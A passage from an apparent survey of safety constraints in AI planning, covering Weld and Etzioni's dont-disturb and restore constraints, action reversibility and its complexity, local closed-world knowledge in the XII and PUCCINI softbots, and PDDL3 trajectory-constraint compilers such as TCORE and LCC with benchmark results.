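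The other reason is that clean-up goals may seldom interfere with each other. A set of goals is serialisable if the planner can achieve them one at a time, in some order, without undoing earlier progress, and trivially serialisable if every order works. Weld and Etzioni conjecture that, for a partial-order planner, most clean-up goals are trivially serialisable with respect to each other. For instance, after searching thirty mail files, the planner can deal with the thirty "compress" goals in any order.

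Planning has two phases because the order in which the planner handles the user's goal and the clean-up goals can matter. If it starts with the clean-up goal "the mail file is compressed at the end", it will find that the file is already compressed and plan to leave it alone. It must then abandon that decision when it plans the printing. If it plans the printing first, it only has to add a step to compress the file again.

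If the conjecture holds and each mess takes only a few steps to clean up, the extra planning grows in proportion to the number of clean-up goals. Weld and Etzioni go further and say it grows in proportion to the length of the original plan. That holds when each action disturbs a limited number of things. But a single command that uncompresses a folder of a thousand files creates a thousand clean-up goals, so the work also depends on the number of files. The paper gives no proof or measurements to support the conjecture, only Weld and Etzioni's experience with a few domains.

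### What makes an action reversible

Later researchers have studied reversibility in its own right and defined it exactly. An action *a* is reversible in a state *s* if, after performing *a* in *s*, the agent can return to exactly *s* through some sequence of actions. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) distinguishes this from two stronger properties. An action is universally reversible if it is reversible in every state where the agent can perform it. It is universally and uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions, called a reverse plan, undoes it in all of those states.

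The disk task provides an example of each, if the softbot also has a command that fetches a file from tape:

| Property | Example | How the agent undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible in some states | delete the mail file | fetch it from tape, if it has a tape copy |
| Reversible in every state | compress *f* | uncompress *f*, or do nothing if *f* was already compressed |
| Reversible in every state by one sequence | uncompress *f* | compress *f* |

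An agent can apply "compress *f*" whether or not the file is already compressed, and the file ends up compressed either way. No single reverse plan can restore both starting states, so the agent has to remember which one it came from. "Uncompress *f*" requires a compressed file, so the state to restore is always the compressed one.

Reversible actions help an agent tidy up but don't guarantee that it can, because restoring a condition may conflict with the user's goal. Suppose the user wants a working fridge, the fridge has blown its fuse, and the only other fuse that fits is in a lamp. Removing the lamp's fuse is reversible, but putting it back stops the fridge. The agent therefore can't achieve the user's goal and also satisfy a restore constraint on "the lamp has a fuse".

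A plan can also be tidy without being reversible. In the disk task, no action can unprint a page, but uncompressing *f*, printing it and compressing it again still satisfies restore(compressed(*f*)), because that constraint applies only to the file's compression. An agent that reversed everything it had done would also undo the user's goal.

Reversible actions are also valuable because they can't lead into a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Schwartz, Boockmann and Martin (2024), in *On domain generators for the evaluation of action reversibility in STRIPS*, add that a plan of only reversible actions can withstand a change of goal partway through, because the agent can always return to an earlier state.

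### Finding a way back

When an agent knows which state it came from, returning to it is an ordinary planning problem. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) point out in *Undoing the effects of action sequences* that deciding in advance whether the agent can undo an action is harder, because the state it must return to is usually unknown.

*Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, an earlier version of the work, starts from the problem of recovering when a plan goes wrong. Its example is a shopper who picks up the wrong, more expensive milk. If she notices in time, she can put it back, take the right one and continue with her original plan. The method builds a library of reverse plans before the agent starts work. Each entry contains a sequence of actions, a reverse plan for it, and any condition under which the reverse plan works.

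The method for finding these entries gives every fluent a duplicate that no action can change. Each duplicate starts with the same value as its original, and the goal is for every fluent to match its duplicate at the end. A plan that achieves this from every possible starting state always returns to the state where it began, so if it is cut in two at any point, the second part reverses the first.

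The library covers whole sequences as well as single actions, because undoing a sequence may take fewer steps than undoing each action in turn. In one example, an agent throws and carries the same block four times, and carrying the block back to its original place undoes all four moves. Some sequences are also reversible even though their individual actions are not. Once the library exists, the agent can assemble a reverse plan from it in polynomial time.

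Building the library is the computationally hard part. Eiter and colleagues allow actions with uncertain results, and in their setting, deciding whether a single reverse action exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For a reverse plan of polynomially bounded length, the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete. Researchers generally believe that both classes are harder than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A proposed reverse plan is hard to check because it has to work from every state in which the agent might have performed the original action.

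Requiring a fixed reverse plan is often too strict. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) lets the agent observe its surroundings and choose its next step accordingly. In the paper's example, a satellite has switched off an instrument. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target, recalibrate and turn back. The actions needed depend on where the satellite was pointing, which the agent can observe.

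Their method turns the question "can the agent always undo this action?" into a planning problem for existing software. For each fluent the action leaves alone, the translation records whether it was true or false beforehand and whether it currently has that value. The undo plan may change such a fluent along the way but must restore its original value by the end. For fluents the action overwrites, like "compressed" in "compress *f*", the earlier value may be lost, so the method solves a separate problem for each value the fluent might have had.

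Daum and colleagues also define a weaker property that is closer to what a restore constraint requires. An action is rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, even if other things have become true. In one benchmark, rewinding a film makes "the film is rewound" true permanently, so the agent can't undo the action exactly. The action is still rectifiable because the only fluent it makes false is "the counter is at zero", and the agent can reset the counter. Rectifiability is enough for a restore constraint on a single fluent, provided that the repair doesn't interfere with the goal.

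Tests of rectifiability covered 35 domains from planning competitions. In nine, a simple check showed that each action's effects could be repaired by a single action. The planner found longer repairs in four more domains, usually in under a second, though the satellite domain took more than four minutes. In 17 domains, it proved that many actions were not always rectifiable. Some of these negative results are misleading because the method may include states that can never occur. In one domain, the test classified many actions as non-rectifiable even though the agent can undo every action from any state it could reach.

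The same paper includes a more practical test, on a model of 35 operations for managing servers in Amazon's cloud. Resizing a server, for example, requires stopping and restarting it, and restarting can overwrite settings that no available command will restore. An earlier tool classified these operations correctly only after someone supplied missing preconditions by hand, whereas the new method could find the necessary information automatically.

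### How hard the question is

Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, showed that deciding whether an agent can undo an action is, in general, at least as hard as planning itself. This is because we can add two actions to any planning problem: "start", which leads from a new, otherwise unused state to the problem's initial state, and "finish", which leads from any goal state back to the new state. The agent can undo "start" exactly when it can get from the initial state to a goal state, so a program that recognises reversible actions could also determine whether the original problem has a solution.

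Finding a way to undo an action is much easier when one fixed sequence of actions works from every state. Chrpa and colleagues proved that such a sequence can only involve variables that appear in the action's own precondition, so a planner can ignore all other variables while looking for it. To find out whether a truck can always return after driving down a one-way road from A to B, the planner only has to search the road map for a route from B to A, whatever the truck is carrying. If there is no route, the move is irreversible from every state. This simplification no longer applies if the truck may enter only unoccupied places, because a return route through a third place, C, then depends on whether C is free.

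Recent work has extended the theory to actions with several possible outcomes. Such an action is weakly reversible if, after every outcome, the agent has a chance of returning to the earlier state. It is strongly reversible if the agent is certain to return eventually, assuming that every possible outcome of an action will occur at some point if the agent keeps repeating it. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) works out the complexity of both. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) studies reversibility for general descriptions such as "load any package onto any truck", where one proof could cover every package and truck.

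| Can the agent undo … | Complexity |
|---|---|
| an action with one outcome? | PSPACE-complete |
| an action with several outcomes, possibly? | PSPACE-complete |
| an action with several outcomes, with certainty? | EXPTIME-complete |
| every instance of a general description, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| every instance, from every state, by one sequence? | PSPACE-complete |

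EXPTIME and EXPSPACE contain the problems that a computer can solve with exponential time and exponential memory, respectively. If the user can attach any logical condition to the states being considered and the set of objects is not fixed, no program can answer the question in every case. The last row is encouraging because restore constraints usually apply to all objects of a kind. A single check shows that the agent can reverse "uncompress *f*" for every file, including files that do not exist yet.

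All of these results treat reversibility as yes-or-no. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, ask how much it would cost the agent to return to its earlier state. Their example is a shopping agent for which most actions cost 1 and returning a delivered item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs 1 to undo, because the agent either removes the item or, if it has sold out, searches again.

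After placing an order, the agent has to cancel it or return the item, then search for the item and add it again, to have it back in the cart unordered. The recovery cost is at least 3 if the item has not shipped and at least 12 if it has. It has no upper limit, because the item may repeatedly sell out before the agent can add it. Placing the order still counts as strongly reversible, because the agent will succeed eventually. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking an action unless it can guarantee an acceptable recovery cost.

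### What a restored state can hide

The restore constraint permits any amount of disturbance as long as the planner undoes it by the end of the plan. A road robot could leave its steam roller on the highway for a week and still be tidy if its last action was to remove it. This delay does no harm in the classical model, where no car can come along in the meantime, but it could on a real highway. A user who cares about the delay needs a constraint on the intermediate states.

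Tidiness also depends on the agent finishing its plan. Dont-disturb constraints hold after every step, so an agent that stops halfway through a safe plan has still respected them. But if the power fails just after the softbot prints the mail file, the file stays uncompressed. The road robot might break down with the oil slick still on the road. Clean-up steps often come at the end of a plan, so they are the steps an interruption is most likely to prevent.

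A planner can satisfy a restore constraint without undoing the damage if its description of the world omits something important. Suppose the fluents record files by name alone, and the agent has a command that creates an empty file. After the agent deletes paper.tex to free space, it gets the clean-up goal "a file named paper.tex is on the disk". It can achieve this goal by creating an empty file with that name. Every restore constraint then holds and disk use is still low, but the paper's contents are lost. The clean-up goal makes this result more likely, because the planner will accept any action that makes the fluent true.

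Real undo commands have similar gaps. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that software agents classify their actions before taking them. It distinguishes exact restoration from compensation, which makes up for an effect without reversing it, as a refund does. Experiments supported several of the classifications, but there was an exception involving a merge in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, and some restoration depended on which browser the agent used.

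The paper concludes that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The agent also needs a record of the earlier state, permission to restore it and a verified recovery method. It must avoid overwriting later work, and it can't count on reversing effects outside the system. For example, an agent that has sent an email by mistake can restore every fluent it tracks by deleting the message from its outbox, but the recipient may already have read it.

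## How can an agent protect things it has not observed?

Dont-disturb and restore both compare later states with the initial state W₀. The agent in the disk task knew W₀ completely, but an agent on a real network can't know all of it. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994), in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, point out that no agent knows the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach through the Internet.

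A classical planner makes the closed-world assumption that any fluent missing from its description of the world is false. Suppose a directory named old holds thesis.tex, which has no tape copy, and the softbot has never listed that directory. The description does not include "thesis.tex is on the disk", so the planner takes it to be false. According to that description, emptying the directory destroys nothing that existed at the start, so the step passes the safety test.

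Marking the fluent as unknown would not be enough, because Weld and Etzioni define W₀ as "the logical theory describing the initial state of the world". If that theory contains nothing about thesis.tex, it doesn't entail that the file is on the disk or on tape, so the "if" condition in their formula is not met and the file is unprotected. The formula protects the thesis only if W₀ means the actual state of the disk, but then the agent can't always tell whether its plan is safe. Weld and Etzioni's group at the University of Washington was already working on planners that did not need complete information.

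### Finding a file without creating one

*An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, a language for describing goals and commands to a planner with incomplete information. The group's first softbot, Rodney, used it to plan with more than forty Unix commands. In UWL a fluent can be true, false or unknown. Effects labelled "cause" change the world, while effects labelled "observe" change only what the agent knows. The command wc, which counts the words in a file, has only "observe" effects.

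Goals need a similar distinction. Suppose the user wants the softbot to find the file named core-dump and delete it. If the planner treats "some file is named core-dump" as an ordinary goal, it can achieve it by renaming paper.tex to core-dump. The next step then deletes the paper. Etzioni and colleagues use this example to show that when a description refers to a particular object, the agent must not make a different object fit it. UWL therefore has three kinds of goal:

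- **satisfy**(P): make P true, or observe that it is true, by any means.
- **find-out**(P): determine that P is true without changing P in the process.
- **hands-off**(P): do nothing that changes P.

With a find-out goal, renaming paper.tex no longer counts as success. The softbot has to search the directories until it finds the right file, without changing any names.

An agent can obey a hands-off constraint without knowing whether P is true, which is its main advantage over dont-disturb. Etzioni and colleagues suggest placing one on "*f* is a file" to stop Rodney from deleting any files. This would protect thesis.tex even in a directory that Rodney had never listed. But the constraint forbids too much. Read literally, it also forbids creating files, much like dont-disturb(P ∧ ¬P). It forbids deleting notes.tex too, even though that file has a tape copy, so Rodney could never complete the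 disk task. To allow safe deletions, the agent needs facts about the tape.

### Knowing that a list is complete

The tape-or-disk constraint covers every file. If a command deletes one named file, the planner only has to check that file. To empty a directory safely, it has to check every file inside. It can't mark a file as "unknown" if it has no record of that file, so it also needs confirmation that its list of files is complete.

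Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, call this local closed-world knowledge, or LCW. Their planner, XII, extends UCPOP and alternates between planning and carrying out steps. It keeps one database of facts and another that records where the first is complete. The formula LCW(Φ) means that, for every substitution θ:

if Φθ is true in the world, then Φθ is in the database of facts

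After the softbot lists every file in the directory old with "ls -a", XII records LCW("*f* is in old"). When XII later needs to know whether a file is in old, it checks the database of facts. If the file is missing there but the LCW formula covers it, XII applies the closed-world assumption and answers "false". If no such formula covers it, XII answers "unknown".

XII has two ways to achieve a goal about all the files in a directory, and both would help a planner protect them. Sometimes it can use a single command, such as "chmod g+r *", which makes every file in a directory readable by the user's group. A command that copied every file in old to tape would likewise make it safe to empty the directory, and the softbot would not need a list of the files. Otherwise XII first obtains LCW and then plans for each file separately. The softbot would list old, find out which files have tape copies,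 and back up the rest.

The agent's own actions can make the list incomplete again. If the plan moves draft.tex into old after the softbot has checked the tape copies, the softbot may not know whether draft.tex has a tape copy. XII treats such a step as a threat to the causal link that protects the LCW. It can move the step to another point in the plan or find out whether the file has a copy. Moving a file out of old poses no threat, because the softbot still knows about all the remaining files. XII assumes that nobody else secretly changes the directory.

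Golden and colleagues tested XII on two sets of file searches and moves, with and without LCW:

| Problems | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | CPU seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 13 solvable | with LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | with LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

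Without LCW, the softbot hit the limit of 100 CPU seconds on eight problems in the first set and one in the second, so the table understates the difference. In a typical file search, it ran "ls" 16 times more than necessary. Maintaining the LCW database added less than 15% to the time spent on each plan. These tests measured speed and included no safety constraints, but they show that an agent that must look before acting can save a lot of time by remembering where it has already looked.

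### Referring to the initial value

To satisfy a restore constraint, the agent has to know what to restore, but its own actions can destroy the evidence. Suppose the softbot doesn't know whether the mail file is compressed, and runs "compress" on it. The file is now compressed either way, so the softbot can no longer tell its original condition by looking at it.

Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, made it possible to ask about the original condition directly. They introduced the goal "initially" as part of SADL, a successor to UWL. Golden, in *Leap Before You Look* (1998), describes a planner called PUCCINI that uses SADL, and gives these definitions:

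| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| satisfy(P) | P is true at the end, and the agent knows that it is |
| hands-off(P) | the agent does not change P |
| initially(P, *tv*) | by the end, the agent knows P's truth value, *tv*, at the time it received the goal |

An action that changes P can't achieve initially(P, *tv*), because it only obscures the initial value. Once the agent has discovered that value, it may change P freely. A user can therefore express requests such as "find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it to kr.tex". The goals for the file *f* are initially("*f* is named paper.tex") and satisfy("*f* is named kr.tex"). Two satisfy goals would require the file to have both names at the end, and a hands-off goal on its name would forbid the renaming.

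Golden notes that "initially" and "satisfy" together can express tidiness. For the mail file, the demand is:

initially(compressed(mail), *tv*) ∧ satisfy(compressed(mail), *tv*)

Because *tv* is the same in both parts, the final value must match the initial one. The softbot checks whether the file is compressed, uncompresses it if necessary, and prints it. It then compresses the file again only if the file was compressed at the start.

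This demand is stronger than restore(compressed(*f*)), which protects only files that were compressed at the start. It also requires the agent to learn the initial value even if its plan never touches the file, so applying it to every file would mean inspecting the whole disk. A planner can avoid most of that work by adding the demand only for fluents that a step would change, as Weld and Etzioni's clean-up phase does. But that phase comes after their planner has planned the main task. XII and PUCCINI may already have carried out some steps by then, so they would have to check the initial value before running any step that could overwrite it.

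### Acting first and checking later

Many earlier planners required the agent to know in advance that an action would have the intended effect. Golden considers this too strict. An agent that wants to know whether the combination of a safe is 31-24-15 can dial that number and see, but under this rule it would have to know the answer before it could try.

PUCCINI can instead assume that a condition holds, act, and check afterwards. It records this commitment as a verification link, which runs from the action to a later observation and protects the condition in between. The later step must be an observation, because making the condition true afterwards would not show whether it was true when the agent acted.

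PUCCINI solved all ten of the tasks Golden gave it, which included finding web pages, printing files and changing permissions. A version that could check a condition only through the same action that relied on it solved eight, and a version with no verification links solved two. Golden cautions that the last comparison is not entirely fair, because the descriptions of commands such as "ls" relied on these links. The extra flexibility added little to the search. On the tasks that the restricted versions could solve, they considered the same number of plans as the full version, except for one task where the count fell from 198 to 181. XII attempted seven of the tasks and failed on three, two of which needed "initially".

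Checking afterwards is reasonable when a wrong assumption only wastes a step. Etzioni and colleagues had already accepted that a softbot might assume it had permission to use a file and replan if it got an error. But a softbot that checks afterwards may find that it has broken a dont-disturb constraint. If it deletes notes.tex assuming the file has a tape copy, then reads the tape and finds none, the file is lost. Golden recognizes such cases, noting that if the safe has an alarm, trying every combination is a bad idea and the agent should find out the right one first. A planner with dont-disturb constraints would need this caution only for actions that might break one of them.

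### Forbidding, looking, or preparing for every case

Suppose the softbot is considering "delete notes.tex". The violation function returns "notes.tex is not on tape", but the softbot doesn't know whether this is true. The strictest policy is to forbid any action that might violate the constraint. This policy requires no observation, but it also blocks harmless deletions, and it restricts the agent more when the agent knows less. A new softbot that had never read the tape could not delete any of the user's original files directly.

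The agent can instead look first, and go ahead with the deletion if the tape holds a copy. But a command that gathers information has its own preconditions, and meeting them can take any amount of planning. Golden and colleagues therefore call the effort of redundant sensing "potentially unbounded". Weld and Etzioni raise a related worry that an agent trying to prevent harm by others might neglect useful work and spend all its time checking for danger.

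Preparing to observe something can also violate a safety constraint. In XII's description of "ls", the directory must be readable, and this precondition is a satisfy goal, which the planner may achieve by any means. It could therefore make a private directory readable just to list its contents, breaking a constraint that the directory stay private. The planner has to apply the violation test to steps that prepare for an observation as well as to steps that pursue the user's goal.

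Sometimes an agent can act safely without checking what it hasn't observed. If it backs up notes.tex before deleting it, a copy survives whether or not the file was already on tape. At worst, the backup is unnecessary. This is a conformant plan, which *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) defines as a sequence of actions that achieves the goal from every initial state compatible with the available information. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* (Eiter, Faber and colleagues, 2001) calls it a secure plan and adds that it must work however the state evolves, which matters when actions have uncertain results.

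The same idea extends dont-disturb to incomplete information. Let B be the set of all initial states compatible with what the agent knows. A plan is safe if it satisfies the original definition no matter which state in B is W₀. Since thesis.tex exists in some states in B, the plan has to protect it, even though the agent has never seen it. Looking removes states from B. After the softbot lists the directory and finds it empty, no remaining state contains thesis.tex there, so the planner no longer has to protect it.

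Finding a plan that works for every state in B is hard. With only twenty unknown fluents, B can contain more than a million states. In the planning language that Eiter and colleagues studied, deciding whether an ordinary plan exists is PSPACE-complete, while deciding whether a secure plan exists is NEXPTIME-complete, which researchers generally believe is harder. If the number of steps is fixed, the problem is NP-complete for ordinary plans and Σ₃ᵖ-complete for secure ones.

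Testing a single step against a constraint is much easier. For "delete notes.tex", the violation function shows that only the tape copy matters, so the planner can assume there is no copy and ignore every other unknown fluent. It then has to choose between making a copy and looking for one. For a small file, making a second copy may take less time than reading the tape, but for a directory of several hundred gigabytes, reading the tape is probably quicker. If the tape is full and the drive can't read it, neither option is possible and the softbot has to leave the file alone.

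## How do modern planners keep a condition true throughout a plan?

In 1994 Weld and Etzioni judged that planners that could handle goals that apply over a period of time were too inefficient to use. Planning researchers have since agreed on a standard language for such goals and found ways to make ordinary planners satisfy them.

PDDL3, a successor to the 1998 Planning Domain Definition Language, lets users set trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Gerevini and Long (2006) presented it in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* for the fifth International Planning Competition. Under the 1998 rules, an agent could expose private files during its task as long as it made them private again before finishing. A PDDL3 user can forbid this with a constraint that the files stay private throughout the plan.

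A trajectory constraint can belong to a single problem or to the domain file, which describes the actions and applies to every problem that uses them. Gerevini and Long suggest putting safety conditions, such as laws and operating procedures, in the domain file. An agent can physically break these, but every valid plan must respect them.

### What PDDL3 can express

A plan of *n* actions passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the initial state. The constraint "always φ", where φ is a formula about a single state, has this definition:

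⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩ ⊨ always φ if and only if sᵢ ⊨ φ for every *i* from 0 to *n*

The other main constraints place φ differently in the sequence:

| Constraint | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | paper.tex is on the disk or on tape |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | all the blocks are on the table at the same moment |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during one unbroken run of states at most | the mail file is uncompressed for a single stretch |
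| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in a state, ψ was true in an earlier one | paper.tex is off the disk only if it was on tape before |
| at end φ | φ is true in the last state | the mail file is compressed |

A user has to choose among these constraints carefully. The "sometime-before" example still allows the softbot to destroy every copy of the file. It can back up paper.tex, erase the tape copy and then delete the file from the disk, because the constraint requires only that the file was on tape at some earlier moment. Only the "always" constraint in the first row ensures that a copy exists throughout the plan.

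PDDL3 can also set time limits. Gerevini and Long give the example of a rover that must reach its recharging point within 10 time units whenever its energy falls below 5. A user could use the same form to require the road robot to clear the highway within eight hours of blocking it, whereas a restore constraint sets no such limit.

Any constraint can be hard or soft. A valid plan must satisfy every hard constraint but may violate soft ones, which PDDL3 calls preferences. Each preference has a weight, and the planner tries to minimise the total weight of the preferences its plan violates, plus any other quantities the user wants minimised.

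### Translating the 1994 constraints

A dont-disturb constraint protects each instance of a condition that is true at the start. In PDDL3 it becomes one "always" constraint for each of those instances:

dont-disturb(C) = always Cθ, for every θ such that s₀ ⊨ Cθ

In the disk task, the tape-or-disk rule produces three constraints, one each for paper.tex, notes.tex and the mail file. The translation matches the original definition exactly, because each instance was selected for being true in s₀ and "always" adds only the requirement that it stay true in s₁, …, sₙ.

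The restore constraint can be translated in two ways. Its formal definition corresponds to a hard "at end Cθ" for every instance that is true at the start and that the goal does not contradict. As with the original definition, no plan for the disk task is then valid if there is a restore constraint on the files on the disk. Making each "at end Cθ" a preference comes closer to what Weld and Etzioni wanted, because direct orders can then override tidiness. The softbot may delete one file and incur a penalty, but deleting two would incur a larger penalty.

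The two-phase method of 1994 could break the seal on a bottle when it could have used the tap instead. A planner that minimises penalties also avoids this mistake, because it takes the seal into account from the start when it compares the two plans. But it has to compare plans, which Weld and Etzioni had wanted to avoid.

The penalty also depends on how the preference is written. Gerevini and Long show that a single preference for every tourist to visit Paris counts as one violation however many tourists miss it, while a separate preference for each tourist counts one violation per person who misses it. Suppose the softbot uncompresses thirty mail files and cannot compress one of them again. Under a single preference covering all thirty, it incurs the full penalty whether or not it compresses the other twenty-nine. The user therefore needs thirty preferences, just as the 1994 algorithm posts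 a separate clean-up goal for each file.

Weights are hard to set when tidiness competes with other costs. If leaving a file uncompressed costs less than the action of compressing it, the planner will leave the mess. Gerevini and Long point out that to put a constraint ahead of, say, the duration of the plan, the user needs a weight larger than any duration the plan might have, and may not know one. Their solution is to minimise

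violations of C + (1 − 1/total time)

For any plan that lasts at least one time unit, the second term is below 1, so saving time can never outweigh a violation. Time only matters when choosing between plans that do equally well on C.

### When the condition is already false

Unlike dont-disturb, "always" requires the condition to hold in the initial state too. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies the simplest kind of trajectory constraint, an avoid condition, which is a formula φ that must be false in every state of the plan. "Avoid φ" means the same as "always not φ".

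Suppose φ is "other people can read at least one of Gore's files", and Gore's .plan file is readable when the agent receives its goal. The initial state satisfies φ and is therefore forbidden, so no plan complies, including doing nothing or making the .plan file private at the user's request. Under dont-disturb, the agent can carry out its task or make the .plan file private, as long as it doesn't expose any of Gore's other files.

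Refusing to begin may be right for some hazards. A laboratory robot that must never work while gas is leaking has good reason not to start an experiment during a leak. But when a rule covers thousands of files, refusing to begin would let one old violation stop all work. The translation of dont-disturb avoids this by leaving out the instances that are false at the start.

Soft constraints can fail in the opposite way. In *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, Percassi and Gerevini (2019) remove any "always" preference that is false in the initial state and add its penalty to the cost of every plan. This is correct, because no plan can satisfy the preference. But if a single preference requires all of Gore's files to be unreadable at all times, the readable .plan file makes the planner drop the whole preference. Exposing the other files then adds no further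 penalty.

### Ways to enforce "always"

Most methods are compilations, which rewrite a problem with constraints as an ordinary planning problem. Any existing planner can then solve it. Steinmetz and colleagues tested three compilations for avoid conditions.

The most direct way to keep a condition φ false throughout a plan is to add "φ is false" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. A planner can still consider an action that makes φ true, but no action is applicable in the resulting state, and the goal does not hold there.

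The weakness of this method is the size of the formulas. Many planners first convert every action's precondition into disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of which is a list of facts joined by "and". Suppose φ forbids a truck to use both roads in any of twenty pairs. The truck must then leave at least one road in each pair unused, and choosing one from each pair gives 2²⁰ alternatives, more than a million.

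A second compilation uses an automaton, a small machine that changes location as the plan proceeds. For an avoid condition it has only two locations, and it moves from the first to the second when φ becomes true. The compiled problem updates the automaton after each action, and the plan cannot continue once the automaton has left its first location. The planner still has to convert the formula, but only once.

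The third compilation uses a derived predicate, "avoid", which is a fluent whose value follows from a rule instead of from the effects of actions. The rule makes "avoid" true whenever φ is true, and every action and the goal require "avoid" to be false. The long formula then appears only in the rule. However, not all planners support derived predicates.

A planner that searches forward from the initial state can also do without compilation. It can test each new state against φ and discard the state if φ is true. This pruning needs no change to the actions or the goal.

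### Regression as a compiler

*On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) introduces TCORE, a compiler that prevents an action from violating a condition that must stay true. TCORE works out what must be true before the action for the condition to be true afterwards, and adds that to the action's preconditions.

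This is regression again, in a version that can handle conditional effects and formulas containing "or". To regress φ through an action *a*, TCORE replaces every fluent *f* in φ with

Γ(*f*, *a*) ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬Γ(¬*f*, *a*))

where Γ(*f*, *a*) is the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and Γ(¬*f*, *a*) the condition under which *a* makes it false. In words, *f* is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action does not make it false.

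For example, a constraint might require that paper.tex always be on the disk or on tape. The action "delete paper.tex" makes "paper.tex is on the disk" false, so regression replaces that half of the formula with False. The action does not affect the tape, so the other half stays as it is. This leaves "paper.tex is on tape", which TCORE adds as a new precondition of the deletion. Regressing the same constraint through "delete notes.tex" leaves it unchanged, so TCORE adds nothing to that action.

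The new precondition is the same subgoal that Weld and Etzioni's planner produces by evading. When an action has conditional effects, it is also the same subgoal that confronting produces. For example, the command "mv paul mary" destroys the file M if M is named mary when the command runs. Regressing "M exists or M is on tape" through the command gives "M exists and is not named mary, or M is on tape". The planner can therefore either make sure M has another name or put M on tape, whichever is easier.

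TCORE also closes the gap in the 1994 rule for disavowing an effect, which could let the softbot delete the user's only copy of thesis.tex. Regardless of the file's history, TCORE gives "delete thesis.tex" the precondition that the file is on tape, so the softbot can't delete the disk copy after erasing the tape.

For the other trajectory constraints, Bonassi and colleagues add fluents to the compiled problem to record what has happened so far. For "sometime-before φ ψ", one fluent becomes true when ψ first holds, and no action may make φ true until then. For "sometime φ", a fluent records that φ has been true, and the goal requires that fluent. "Always" needs no such fluent, because it can be checked in each state without knowing the earlier ones.

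Bonassi and colleagues tested TCORE on 416 problems they made from the domains of the fifth planning competition. They collected plans for problems with preferences, then turned the preferences that a plan satisfied into hard constraints, so every problem had at least one solution. Each system had 30 minutes per problem. TCORE solved 311 problems with a standard planner called LAMA. An automaton-based compiler by Baier and McIlraith solved 235 with the same planner, and OPTIC, the best of the planners that handle the constraints directly, solved 228.

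The totals combine domains with very different results. In the planetary rover domain, TCORE solved 92 of 94 problems and the automaton-based compiler solved 35. In the domain about buying goods at several markets, TCORE solved only 22 of 98 and the automaton-based compiler solved 58. OPTIC was usually faster than TCORE on the problems OPTIC could solve, because compilation takes time, but OPTIC ran out of time on many problems that TCORE could solve.

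These results weaken Weld and Etzioni's 1994 objection to planning with temporal goals. They also support their broader strategy of limiting what a user can express so that a planner can check it quickly. PDDL3 does not allow nested temporal constraints. The automaton-based compilers can handle them, and Bonassi and colleagues attribute TCORE's advantage to giving up that generality.

### Compiling without listing every combination

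TCORE did badly in the market domain because it has to ground the problem first. Grounding replaces a general action such as "load this container on this truck at this place" with a separate action for every combination of objects. For the freight company with 250 trucks, TCORE would have to examine all 45 million instances of that one action. On several market problems it never finished grounding.

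*Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) presents two compilers that avoid this by working on the general actions. Planning researchers call such methods lifted.

The first, LiftedTCORE, also uses regression, but it writes the choice of object into the formula. For the general action "delete *f*" and the constraint on paper.tex, the new precondition is:

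(paper.tex is on the disk ∧ *f* ≠ paper.tex) ∨ paper.tex is on tape

The softbot may delete paper.tex only if a tape copy exists, but it may delete any other file. Weld and Etzioni's safety test could reject a harmless deletion when the planner had not yet chosen which file to delete. A planner that searches forward chooses the file before it checks the precondition, so it can use the exact condition.

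The second, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), does not use regression. For "always φ", it adds φ to the preconditions of every action, much like the simplest compilation for avoid conditions. To check the final state, it also adds an action called "fin", which must come last and has φ as a precondition. LCC therefore detects a violation one step late. In the planner's search, the softbot can delete the only copy of paper.tex, after which no further action is possible, including "fin", whereas LiftedTCORE makes the deletion itself impossible.

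Mantenoglou and colleagues compared the compilers on 280 tasks from the seven domains of the most recent planning competition. Half the tasks had constraints about particular objects, and half had constraints that used "for all" or "there exists". They again used LAMA as the planner, with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

| | LCC | LiftedTCORE | TCORE | Automaton-based compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
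| Tasks solved, of 280 | 246 | 238 | 245 | 158 |
| Average number of actions after compilation | 8 | 7 | about 21,000 | not reported |
| Average compilation time, constraints on particular objects | 0.003 s | 0.023 s | 4.5 s | not reported |

The automaton-based compiler could not process two of the seven domains, which accounts for much of its lower score. TCORE's largest compiled problem had 411,000 actions and 1.8 million effects.

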